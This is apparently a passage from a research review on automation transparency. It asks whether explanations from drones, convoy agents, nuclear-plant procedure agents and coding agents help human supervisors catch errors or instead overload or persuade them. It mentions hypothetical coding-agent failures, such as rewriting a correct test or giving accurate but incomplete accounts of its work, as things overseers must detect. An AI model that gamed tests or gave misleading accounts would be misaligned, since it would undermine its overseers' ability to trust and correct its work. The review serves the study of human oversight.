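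In the same experiment, participants checked more and rejected more of the wrong advice when a wrong decision carried a larger financial penalty, although they also reported more workload. One of the two new experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* used the same kind of incentive and found no effect on accuracy, so it isn't clear how reliably larger penalties help.

### Why people accept advice that they could have checked

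One possible reason is automation bias, in which people stop looking for evidence of their own once they have a recommendation. If this were the main problem, people should examine the same information more carefully without a recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 142 students, 96 of whom saw the system's calculations for each vehicle. In judging whether the calculations were accurate, those 96 students were right on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one.

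That difference was statistically significant but tiny. Students overall also chose the right vehicle less often without recommendations (85% against 89%), and the calculations improved their choices only when shown with a recommendation. At least in this task, the shortcut seems to explain little. Hiding an agent's conclusion so that people will study its evidence could easily do more harm than good.

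Reasons can also persuade people who never check them. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of an AI that wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the sentences praising the special effects. The reviewer does praise the effects, but goes on to call the film terrible. Someone who reads only the highlights has good reason to accept the wrong classification. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found this effect in lay users, who relied more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect, when the model explained them.

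If the richer display in the drone task had mainly persuaded operators to agree, it should have lowered the correct rejection rate, but it did not in the pooled results. Bar graphs may be less persuasive than fluent prose, however. A coding agent's explanations are mostly prose, so the drone results could understate the risk that programmers will be persuaded to accept errors.

A third explanation is that checking often isn't worth the effort. A check pays for itself, on average, if

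q × s × L > k

where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, s is the share of errors that the check would catch, L is the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose a bad edit takes two hours to find and repair later, and looking through the history of the rounding rule would catch 70% of such edits. If the agent is wrong a quarter of the time, the check saves 21 minutes on average, so it is worth spending ten minutes on it. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, the check saves only about four minutes, and a sensible programmer would skip it. But if the agent links to the relevant commit and the check takes one minute, it is worthwhile in both cases.

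This account fits several of the results above. A more reliable Recommender lowers q, so people check less and accept more of its rare errors. Higher stakes raise L, so people check more. The account also implies that people following a reasonable policy will miss some errors. *In Search of Verifiability* distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by the strategy behind it. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person is right 60% of the time, deferring to the AI is a good strategy even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

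Programmers are rarely in such a clear position. They don't know how likely a particular edit is to be wrong, and a colleague or customer may bear the loss, which gives them less reason to check than the organisation would want. Asking them to be more vigilant does little about either problem, but an interface can reduce the time and effort that checking takes.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

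Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, studied the effort of checking an AI's advice in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot test. In some conditions it also showed its proposed path, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

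Highlighting the path led people to accept fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares on each side, but had no detectable effect in small and medium ones. This fits the idea that explanations help people catch wrong answers when they make checking easier. Following a highlighted path through a large maze takes far less effort than finding one, but a small maze is so easy to solve that the path saves hardly any work.

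Listing the same path as written steps, such as "left, left, up", did not help at any maze size. Readers still had to trace each step through the maze, so the explanation contained the evidence but saved them little work. When the researchers instead changed the colour of the path after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version. Paying 50 cents rather than one cent for each correct maze also reduced the acceptance of wrong answers.

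These experiments are good evidence that overtrust depends on how much effort checking takes and isn't just a fixed bias. They are weaker evidence about explanations in general, because the researchers built a visible flaw into every wrong explanation. A coding agent that misunderstands the rounding rule can write a coherent explanation with no visible flaw for the programmer to notice.

*In Search of Verifiability* contrasts the maze with predictions such as whether a defendant will reoffend. An AI can explain its prediction by showing that it gave weight to the defendant's age and previous convictions, but nobody can tell from this whether the prediction is right, because that depends on future events that neither the AI nor the judge can see. A path through a maze may take a long search to find, but once it is shown, anyone can confirm that it works by following it.

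The paper lists 29 comparisons from earlier studies to support this argument. In all five where the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but people did just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence score. However, Fok and Weld, who wrote the paper, decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published, so knowing the results could have influenced their classification.

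A path through the maze can show that an exit is reachable, but a path that hits a wall doesn't show that no other route exists. One path also can't show that an exit is the nearest of three, because that requires the shortest path to each. An agent's claims about code also differ in whether one piece of evidence is enough to prove them. A single commit can show that the rounding rule changed, but no single link can show that nothing else in the codebase still depends on the old rule, so a programmer would have to repeat much of the search to confirm it.

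The comparison with mazes also suggests why the drone display didn't help people catch more errors. Students could do the drone task themselves in about 14 seconds, so it was more like a small maze than a large one. And when the Recommender overlooked a storm, its display lacked a symbol. Students could notice this only by going back to the map and looking for storms, which was much of the work of solving the problem themselves. Programmers face this difficulty when an agent fails to open a file it should have read, because its account of the files it did open may be entirely accurate.

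### Recent tests with language models

Newer studies have tested these ideas on explanations written by language models, and they broadly support the view that people check more when checking takes less effort. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, adding sources to the model's answers reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased appropriate reliance on correct ones. Participants also spent longer on the task, especially when the answer was wrong, and many wrote that they had checked the sources and changed their answer when the two conflicted. These results fit with the idea that sources make checking easy enough for people who would otherwise have accepted the answer.

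In a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people could read the model's explanation or click to reveal passages of evidence. Those who said they relied more on the AI used the explanations more, while those who said they relied on it less used the evidence more. It's unclear which caused which, because cautious people may simply prefer evidence. Either way, offering evidence beside an explanation won't necessarily help the people who rely on the AI most.

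The form of an explanation can affect how many errors people catch, even when its content stays the same. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 people worked solutions to school mathematics problems to check for faulty steps. People who read ordinary text detected 73.5% of the errors. Those who went through the text one highlighted step at a time detected 80.6%, those who saw the solution as simple code detected 82.5%, and those who saw it as a diagram detected 85.6%. All three of these groups were also slightly faster.

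The mathematics was easy, and the researchers had planted the errors. They drew the solutions from a set of 450 wrong examples and 50 correct ones, so the experiment is much more informative about catching wrong solutions than about accepting correct ones. Still, it supports the maze result that people catch more errors when the same reasoning takes less effort to follow.

Better presentation is of limited help, though, if the explanation lacks the information needed to expose the error. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. With so few participants, that difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit.

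For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used language models as the judges. Justifications from more accurate models tended to be less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because those models' wrong answers were harder to catch. Rewriting the justifications in a different style didn't help. Presentation probably matters less to a language model than to a person, because a model doesn't tire of reading dense text, and this could explain the apparent conflict with the results from Zhou and colleagues. The judges did better when the researchers added information from outside the original answer, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem or the results of a separate fact-check.

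## When does more information become too much?

Adding one short detail to an agent's explanation can undo most of the explanation's benefit. In an experiment with a simulated military convoy, people accepted 54% of an agent's wrong suggestions when it gave no reason and 19% when it gave one. When the agent also gave the age of the information behind its reason, they accepted 44%. Such results are usually called information overload, but the term covers at least three problems, each of which needs a different remedy.

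### The convoy experiments

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether seeing an agent's reasons makes people less complacent, measured by how often participants accepted the agent's wrong suggestions. They ran two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory, each with 60 people recruited through a university, with an average age of 21. Participants trained for about an hour and a half and had to score at least 90% on tests of the map symbols and tasks before starting.

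Each participant guided a convoy of three vehicles along a planned route through a simulated city. Icons on a map marked possible hazards, such as a roadside bomb or dense fog, and a commander sent messages saying whether a hazard was real or had cleared. When the convoy approached a hazard, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, which the participant could accept or reject. It made 18 suggestions over three half-hour missions, and six were wrong. Participants also watched camera feeds for hostile people, answered the commander's questions and ignored messages meant for other units. Messages arrived about every 30 seconds.

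RoboLeader's messages differed between three groups of 20. The first group saw only the suggestion. The second also saw the reason for it, such as a possible bomb on the route. The third saw both, plus the number of hours since RoboLeader had received the report. Comparing the first two groups isolates the effect of showing the reason, which experiments with cumulative displays can't do.

The two experiments differed in what participants knew about the detour. In the one-route experiment, the map showed hazards only on the planned route, and the researchers told participants that the detour was at least as safe. In the two-route experiment, the map also showed hazards on the detour, and RoboLeader's reasons listed the hazards on both routes and rated the weight of each as high, medium or low. The table gives the averages and rough values of d′ and c calculated from them.

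| | Suggestion only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **One-route experiment** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (out of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct suggestions rejected (out of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| **Two-route experiment** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (out of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
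| Correct suggestions rejected (out of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

In the one-route experiment, participants who saw the reason caught far more errors and rejected only slightly more good suggestions. This is a better result for oversight than in the drone task, where the richer display mostly helped people accept good advice. RoboLeader's reason probably made checking easier because it named the hazard, so participants knew which of the commander's messages mattered. They could have worked this out from the map, but with the reason they didn't have to.

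Showing the report's age then brought back most of the complacency. The age is relevant in principle, since an old warning is more likely to be out of date. But the researchers never told participants how to use it, and acknowledge that it may have seemed ambiguous. If a bomb was reported four hours ago, for example, someone may have removed it since, or it may still be there.

In the two-route experiment, RoboLeader's reasons made little difference. Participants who saw the age of the reports accepted the most wrong suggestions, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

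In the two-route experiment, among participants who saw only RoboLeader's suggestion, those with the fuller map accepted far fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more than four times as many good ones. Their sensitivity was about the same (1.5 against 1.4), so they had apparently become more inclined to disagree with RoboLeader without getting much better at telling when it was wrong. Wright and colleagues see the low number of wrong acceptances as strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings reduces complacency, even without the agent's reasons, but the increase in rejected good suggestions makes this doubtful.

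Participants who saw the reason did worse with the fuller map, making about 13 correct decisions out of 18, compared with nearly 16 in the one-route experiment. The extra information may not be the only cause, because the decision was also harder. With the simpler map, people could take the detour unless the commander reported that the hazard had cleared. With the fuller map, they had to weigh the hazards on one route against those on the other. The researchers also ran the experiments separately and did not randomly assign people between them.

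### Three problems called overload

An operator may not have enough time to read the information, may not understand it, or may give it attention that another task needs. The table gives an invented example of each problem and the results that would point to it.

| Problem | In the invoicing job | Results that would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little time | The agent starts its next edit before the programmer has finished reading about the last one | Errors increase under a tighter time limit and decrease when people can pause |
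| Unclear meaning | The agent notes that the rounding policy is 14 months old, without saying whether this matters | More time doesn't help, but telling people how to use the information does |
| Diverted attention | The programmer follows the explanation closely and barely looks at the changed line | People do worse on another part of the job, and recover when the explanation is shorter or the other work stops |

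Lack of time is a poor explanation for the one-route result. The age of the report added only a few characters to the message, and once participants acknowledged a suggestion, the simulation paused until they chose. All three groups took about eight seconds on average to decide. Participants who saw the age reported the least time pressure and frustration, although those differences weren't significant after correction for the number of ratings tested.

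Unclear meaning fits the results better, but Wright and colleagues didn't test it directly. They could have told half of the participants how to use the age of a report and checked whether those people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. The age may also have made RoboLeader look more thorough. In the one-route experiment, participants who saw it gave the highest trust ratings, while those who saw only the reason gave the lowest ratings and caught the most errors. Choosing between these displays by users' trust ratings would therefore have favored one that led people to catch fewer errors.

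Some results also suggest that the extra information diverted participants' attention. In the one-route experiment, participants who saw the age of the report did better on questions about their surroundings than those who saw only the reason. The researchers suspect that these participants were neglecting the route decisions. In the two-route experiment, where the messages were much longer, participants who saw the ages spotted about 40 hostile targets on the camera feeds, compared with 48 for those who saw only the reasons (p = 0.052). Participants could read a message before acknowledging it, while the cameras were still running, so the longer messages may well have made them miss some targets.

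### Time pressure and a second task

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants a limit of either 25 or 12 seconds per mission in the drone-assignment task. With the shorter limit, participants used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy overall but did not offset the effects of time pressure.

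Twelve seconds is short for this task. In the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, where students had up to a minute, correct decisions took between 14 and 20 seconds on average, depending on the display. If the richer display mainly saved time, it should have helped most when time was short, but it doesn't seem to have. It was still useful overall. As in the group's other experiments, the gain came mostly from people accepting good advice, and people were more inclined to agree with the advice.

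This kind of time pressure depends partly on how a coding agent works. If the agent stops and asks for approval, the programmer can take as long as they need, as with the paused convoy. An agent that keeps working is closer to the drone task with a time limit, because it may already have built other edits on top of the one under review. An explanation that is manageable with the first agent could therefore be too long with the second.

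In a 2023 experiment from the same laboratory, participants also had to do a second task without automated help. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, more transparency again made people better at telling good advice from bad, mainly because they accepted more of the good advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with advice overall, while decision times and workload didn't change. This is mildly reassuring about displays for busy operators, but an unchanged average doesn't show that the display was as useful during the second task as without it. Busy people who lean towards agreement are also the most likely to let an error through.

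### People differ in how much they can use

The right amount of information may also depend on the operator. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) examined attention control, roughly the ability to focus on what matters and ignore distractions. Participants did the drone task with no, medium or high transparency. Transparency helped people with higher attention control use the advice more accurately, but did not help people with lower attention control.

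This suggests that even a fairly compact display takes some effort to use. Participants with lower attention control didn't benefit from the display, but they apparently didn't do worse either, so the result doesn't show that it harmed anyone. Lack of time and diverted attention fit this result better than unclear meaning does, since people can't work out what an ambiguous detail means by concentrating harder.

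The finding needs replication with other people and tasks. It may not be independent of the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, who used the same three levels of information and measured attention control but did not report those scores in their paper.

The convoy experiments give only partial support. In the two-route experiment, people who rated their own attention control highly made better route decisions, whether or not they saw RoboLeader's reasons. People with lower working memory scores accepted more wrong suggestions, although those scores explained only about 8% of the variation. In the one-route experiment, participants who were better at rotating objects in their minds made better decisions than others when they saw the reason, but not when they also saw the age of the report. With only 20 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed or exaggerated such differences.

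None of these studies tested programmers. People who do well in a demanding technical job may have better attention control than average, in which case the student results would underestimate how well they handle long explanations. But a programmer's attention also varies, and one who can follow a long explanation in the morning may not be able to late in the day or between meetings.

### When more information means less work

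The evidence against a general overload effect is fairly strong. Most of the reviewed studies that measured workload found no increase, and several found a decrease. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, students rated their workload after every mission, and their ratings were slightly lower with the richer display, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

Gegoff and colleagues provide the clearest example, because they compared two amounts of detail with none. One group of students saw no extra information, another saw the final scores the system had calculated for each vehicle, and a third saw both the scores and how the system had calculated them. The table averages results across missions with and without a recommendation.

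| Extra information | Time for a correct decision | Workload (0 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.2 seconds | 51 |
| Final scores | 19.9 seconds | 59 |
| Final scores and the calculation | 15.7 seconds | 53 |

Students who saw the most information were faster and reported less workload than those who saw only the final scores. The two groups were about equally accurate in choosing a vehicle and in judging whether the system's information was correct. The added detail seems to have saved effort without helping people catch more errors.

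This is probably because a final score is hard to check on its own. If the display shows only that a vehicle will arrive in 28 minutes, a careful student has to find the original time on the map, look for a storm on the route, and add its effect. Showing the original 20 minutes, a storm symbol and "+8" as well means the student only has to compare these with the map. Gegoff and colleagues credit the simple graphical symbols, and note that some other drone experiments used text or complex visualisations, which may have burdened participants more.

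The extra information improved students' choices only when they also had a recommendation, and it seemed to take less effort in that case too. It measurably raised workload only when students had no recommendation to check. The difference between the two conditions wasn't statistically significant, so it is only a hint. But it makes sense that information is less of a burden when it helps with a specific decision.

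Lower workload can mean that the display did some of the operator's work, but it can also mean that the operator stopped doing it. In the drone experiments, people reported less workload and rejected about as many wrong recommendations as before, which suggests that the display saved them work. In the one-route convoy experiment, participants who saw the age of the report felt less time pressure than those who saw only the reason, but accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions. Workload ratings are therefore hard to interpret without a count of the errors people caught.

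Fallon, Blaha and colleagues applied a more direct measure, the capacity coefficient, to transparent displays in *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*. The coefficient usually compares how quickly a person responds to two sources of information at once with the speed predicted from their responses to each source alone. A value below 1 means that processing one source slows the processing of the other, and a value of 1 means that it doesn't. This could help distinguish a display that takes effort to process from one that people ignore. But the paper demonstrates the method with data from only one participant, so its results can't show whether transparency generally adds to workload.

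### Why long running text is different

Text explanations can help. In the one-route experiment, one short written reason from RoboLeader helped participants catch many more errors. The reason appeared with the decision it explained and referred to something they could check.

The drone display also had a fixed layout of three bar graphs, so students knew where to look. They had learned what every symbol meant before the experiment began, and the display was complete when they had to decide. A coding agent's reasoning trace, by contrast, has no fixed size or layout, and it keeps growing while the programmer reads. The important fact may be anywhere in the trace, next to ideas that the agent later dropped. The programmer usually can't tell which parts to skip without reading them.

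The trace also has to save more time than it takes to read. Suppose a programmer needs five minutes to search the invoicing library's history for a change to the rounding rule, or one minute with a link to the commit. A 720-word trace takes about three minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If it includes the link, the whole check takes four minutes, slightly less than searching without the trace. If it includes only the claim that the rule changed, reading it and then searching takes eight minutes, and a busy programmer may well read the trace and skip the search.

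A shorter trace would take less time to read and divert less attention, but it wouldn't make unclear statements clearer. "Policy last updated 14 months ago" is six words, and the programmer still has to guess whether it supports the edit. The agent could instead write that the policy is older than the failing test, so the policy can't explain why the test's expected value is out of date. This version is longer, but the programmer can see what to conclude from the date and has two dates to check.

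## Do expert operators benefit?

Professionals can benefit from seeing what automation is doing, at least when the automation is simple. The evidence is much weaker for agents that carry out long tasks on their own. In the one experiment in this report that gave licensed nuclear crews a view of such an agent, the extra displays made the crews worse at noticing problems.

### Nuclear crews

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of an entire power plant. The first two concerned automation that controls single components. For example, an interlock blocks an action until it is safe, and a controller keeps a level or pressure at a set value. These devices can act without the crew noticing, so if a pump stops, the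 crew may not know whether it failed or a protection system switched it off.

The transparent design showed automatic actions next to the component involved, added screens for following controllers and automatic programs in detail, and reported the automation's activities in speech and on the displays, according to a review by van de Merwe and colleagues. Crews using this design detected more deviations in the plant, responded faster to minor and major upsets, and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence. They also rated the work as less complex.

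The second experiment came closest to testing the effect of giving operators a reason. Some crews heard no spoken feedback, some heard which equipment had failed, and some also heard why it had failed. Operators who heard the reason rated their own situation awareness higher. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that this kind of rating may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself, so it's hard to say whether the reason helped the operators act better.

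In the third experiment, an agent started up the plant from cold by carrying out the step-by-step procedures that crews normally follow themselves. The crew monitored the agent and stepped in when something interrupted it. With the less transparent design, they had to infer its progress from plant readings. The more transparent design added two displays showing the current part of the sequence, any alerts, upcoming actions, and the agent's past actions. A programmer who has an agent's plan and action log open beside the code has similar information.

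| Effect of more transparency | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Agent that carries out procedures (experiment 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting deviations in the plant | Better | Worse |
| Checking system information | More | Less |
| Responding to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Achieving goals | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in experiment 2 only | No difference |

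Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews in the third experiment may not have been able to follow the plant and the agent at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention. This is the same problem of diverted attention, now in professional operators. It would also explain why the crews' workload ratings didn't change, since they may have spent the same effort but directed more of it to the separate displays and less to the plant.

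The content of the displays may have mattered as well as their position. They described the agent, but the crew also had to find deviations in the plant. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes a type of failure in which the automation has no information about a fault in the plant, and its normal operation hides the fault from the operators. Even an accurate list of the agent's steps wouldn't reveal such a fault.

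The component experiments differed from the agent experiment in several ways, including the type of automation, the crew's job and the layout of the displays. It's therefore unclear whether transparency failed because the automation was an agent or because its information appeared on separate screens. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency works for component automation and that developers should be cautious about assuming the same for agents. That seems right. One experiment isn't enough to show that transparency harms the supervision of agents, but coding agents are much more similar to the procedure agent than to an interlock.

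### Navigators and a collision-avoidance system

A study of ship navigators had a more encouraging result. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret the displays of an autonomous system that steers a ship to avoid collisions and groundings. The navigators worked through 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The displays had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

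Van de Merwe (2023) divides the work of an automated ship navigation system into four stages: detecting objects, assessing the risk they pose, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out. Each stage produces information that the system can show the supervisor. Showing the detected objects and their risks along with the planned manoeuvre is more useful than showing only that the ship will turn to starboard, because the navigator can compare the system's picture of the traffic with the actual traffic and check whether it has missed, for example, a fishing boat.

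More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. Complex traffic generally reduced their awareness, raised their workload and slowed them down, whichever display they used. But when the display was more transparent, their understanding of the system's reasoning did not decline in complex traffic.

But when the display showed the system's reasoning, the navigators took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions. The researchers therefore advise care in time-critical settings.

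The gain in understanding also partly reflects how legible the display was, since navigators who can see the system's reasons on the screen should be able to report them. The task was to interpret the system, so the results don't show whether the navigators would have stopped a bad manoeuvre.

The design process may have contributed to the success. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what information they need to avoid collisions, then designed the display with five navigators. The display probably showed information that professionals already use, in a form they could recognise, whereas a language model's reasoning trace has not been designed with operators in this way.

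### Army pilots and a disputed result

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, recommend hiding most of the automation's workings from pilots during demanding work, but their own data seem largely to contradict this advice.

Twenty-four qualified US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours, did four simultaneous tasks in a desktop simulation. They responded to warning lights, retuned radios when instructed, kept a moving circle on a target, and balanced the fuel in two tanks. An automated system could take over any of these tasks when its estimate of the pilot's workload rose too high, and hand the task back when the estimate fell too low. The system performed at about the level of a novice or slightly better, with target scores of 80% on three of the tasks and 85% on the other.

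Each pilot completed four ten-minute sessions. In two of them, a "transparent" panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching the automation on and off, and let the pilot adjust how the system made decisions. In the two "opaque" sessions, the pilot saw only the switches for the automation. Handoffs were voluntary in some sessions, where the system suggested a change and the pilot decided, and forced in others, where the system took tasks away and returned them without the pilot's approval.

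The table gives some of the averages. Comprehension and projection are scores from 0 to 1 on questions that the researchers asked during pauses in the simulation.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
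| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Vogl and colleagues report that the transparent display increased workload, worsened multitasking and monitoring of the lights, and reduced comprehension and projection. The table supports only the comprehension result. Multitasking, monitoring and projection were significantly better with the transparent display, and rated workload hardly differed.

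A reversed scale may explain the conflict. The researchers negated the performance scores so that higher numbers would always mean more workload. A multitasking efficiency of 0.62 became −0.62, which is higher than −0.76 but is a worse performance. They seem to have later read the higher numbers as better performance. They did find a difference between the displays when they tested ten workload measures together, but a difference in the overall pattern doesn't show that workload rose. The table may also have the wrong labels. Until someone resolves this, the study is poor support for hiding information from experts.

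Even if the table is correct, it doesn't show that seeing the automation's reasons helped. The transparent panel also gave pilots some control over the system's decisions, which alone could have improved their multitasking.

The handoff had a clearer effect on comprehension, with pilots understanding the situation better when they decided whether to hand over a task. Some of this may be memory, because one question was about which tasks the automation had recently performed, and people tend to remember switches they have pressed. Still, the result suggests that asking operators for a decision keeps them informed in a way that a display may not.

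When the handoff was voluntary, the pilots also spent less time watching the fuel task while the automation ran it. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-placed trust. But the automation was far from perfect, so watching it was reasonable. The study didn't measure whether pilots who watched less also missed more of its mistakes.

### Signallers who understand their automation

For *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed 21 railway signallers at work in four British signalling centres. All had used Automated Route Setting (ARS) for at least five years. ARS uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which train goes first when some are late. The signaller monitors ARS and can block it on a section of track or set a route before it does.

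Every five seconds for 90 minutes, an observer recorded what each signaller was doing. On average, signallers spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. The share of time spent intervening ranged from 1% to 19%, although signallers at the same workstation handled nearly the same traffic. Balfe and colleagues then compared the signallers who intervened most and least at each workstation.

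Signallers who intervened less were more likely to say they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions. They also reported more trust in it. Signallers who spent more time on other things were more likely to find ARS easy to understand.

The study doesn't establish that understanding makes people better overseers, because it didn't assess which of ARS's decisions were bad. Operators who understand the system and interrupt it less may be right to trust it, or they may be complacent. Suppose ARS makes 100 routing decisions in an afternoon, and five of them would delay a train. One signaller steps in five times and corrects all five. Another also steps in five times, but corrects one bad decision and overrides four good ones. The observer would record about the same amount of intervention for both.

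Some questionnaire answers suggest complacency. The signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that they felt certain ARS would cope with a situation even when they had no reason to expect it to, which is close to a definition of overtrust. They were also more likely to agree that ARS gives explicit information on its intended actions, although Balfe and colleagues explain that it doesn't indicate which route it will set. A favourable opinion of the system may have influenced all of these answers, including those about understanding.

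The observations of monitoring favour the more charitable reading, since the signallers don't seem to have stopped paying attention. Those who monitored a lot and those who monitored little gave similar answers about trust and understanding. Nobody left the workstation for three minutes or more, and signallers often sat back while little was happening, then sat up and watched closely when they might need to act. Most also considered ARS less competent than themselves, and they strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption.

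The evidence for the correlation is rather weak. The comparison of intervention levels involved eight signallers in one group and five in the other. With 19 statements and three types of activity, there were 57 possible comparisons, of which about three would reach significance by chance. Nine reached significance, but people who like a system tend to agree with several favourable statements about it, so these aren't nine independent findings. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation with trains running smoothly both times, intervened far more on one occasion than on the other. Observing someone for a single afternoon may therefore be a poor guide to how they usually work.

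The direction of causation is also uncertain. Understanding ARS may lead people to leave it alone, or people who leave it alone may see fewer situations that would make them doubt their understanding.

### Why expertise could help

The best argument for showing reasons to experts is that they, unlike novices, can check those reasons against what they already know. In the invoicing job, a programmer who helped change the rounding rule may remember that the change applied only to invoices in another currency, and so reject the edit without opening a file.

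Experts may also notice omissions in an explanation that novices would miss, since novices can assess only the claims on the screen. An experienced navigator, for example, expects a collision-avoidance system to have accounted for a vessel emerging from behind an island, and will look for it in the risk picture.

Hiding automation from experts can also prevent them from using their skill at all. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* (Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe, 2022) describes the aircraft's two crashes as a catastrophic failure of transparency. An automatic function pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data. An earlier report, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), presents emails between developers and the regulator as evidence that the developers deliberately kept the function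 in the background. According to Skraaning, the automation worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input.

The crashes are a strong argument for telling experts that automation exists and when it is acting, but a weaker one for giving them a long account of its reasoning. A pilot whose aircraft is diving needs to know which system is pushing the nose down and how to switch it off.

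Skraaning and colleagues also describe a reasonable argument for letting fail-safe automation run out of sight, which can free the operator to attend to other things. Programmers already accept this with tools such as compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, and few would want a commentary on every step. A coding agent that might rewrite a correct test is far from fail-safe, so the argument doesn't yet apply to the agent as a whole, though it may apply to routine steps such as formatting a file.

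### Why expertise could make explanations less useful

Explanations that help beginners can hinder people who already know the material. Educational psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. For example, a worked solution to an algebra problem saves a beginner from searching for a method. An advanced student already has a method, so reading the solution and reconciling it with their own approach takes extra effort.

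A coding agent's explanations could easily have this flaw. A paragraph on why computers can't represent some decimal fractions exactly might teach a junior programmer something useful, but a senior one would have to read through familiar material to find the sentence about the test.

However, the expertise reversal effect concerns teaching, where people learn material so they can solve problems themselves later, whereas an operator needs to judge a particular piece of work. Some of what an agent can report is also new to every reader, however skilled. Even an expert programmer can't tell from experience alone whether the agent opened the file that defines the rounding rule. The effect is therefore a good reason to cut general explanations for experts, but not to cut information about what the agent did and what it based its decision on.

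Experts did worse with more information in the third nuclear experiment, but this doesn't demonstrate expertise reversal, because the experiment included no novices, who might have done just as badly with the same displays. The component experiments also show that licensed crews can gain from additional information. To demonstrate a reversal, researchers would have to give novices and experts the same display and task, and find that the display helped the novices and hindered the experts.

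Habit is probably a more serious risk than redundancy. Experts who have seen hundreds of sound explanations may start to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the work is good. This may be one reason the airline pilots mentioned earlier checked recommended diversions less when they saw more information.

Van de Merwe and colleagues cite research suggesting that people accept a system's proposals more often, and respond to them faster, when the system processes information much as they do. Such a system is easier to supervise because the expert doesn't have to translate its reasoning. But an agent that reasons like an experienced programmer may also make the mistakes experienced programmers make, and its supervisor may find those the hardest to notice.

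### Skill in the task and practice with the automation

Skill in the task and practice with a particular automated system could have different effects. Skill helps an operator judge whether a reason is correct, while practice helps them judge when the system tends to go wrong but also gives them time to become complacent.

The table shows how much of each the participants had. None of the studies deliberately varied either one.

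| Study | Skill in the task | Practice with the automation | What the researchers varied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear crews | Licensed operators | Probably little with the procedure agent | Displays |
| Navigators | Professional navigators | Probably little | Transparency and traffic |
| Army pilots | Qualified pilots, but on a generic desktop task | Training and four short practice runs | Display and handoff |
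| Signallers | Experienced signallers | At least five years | Nothing |

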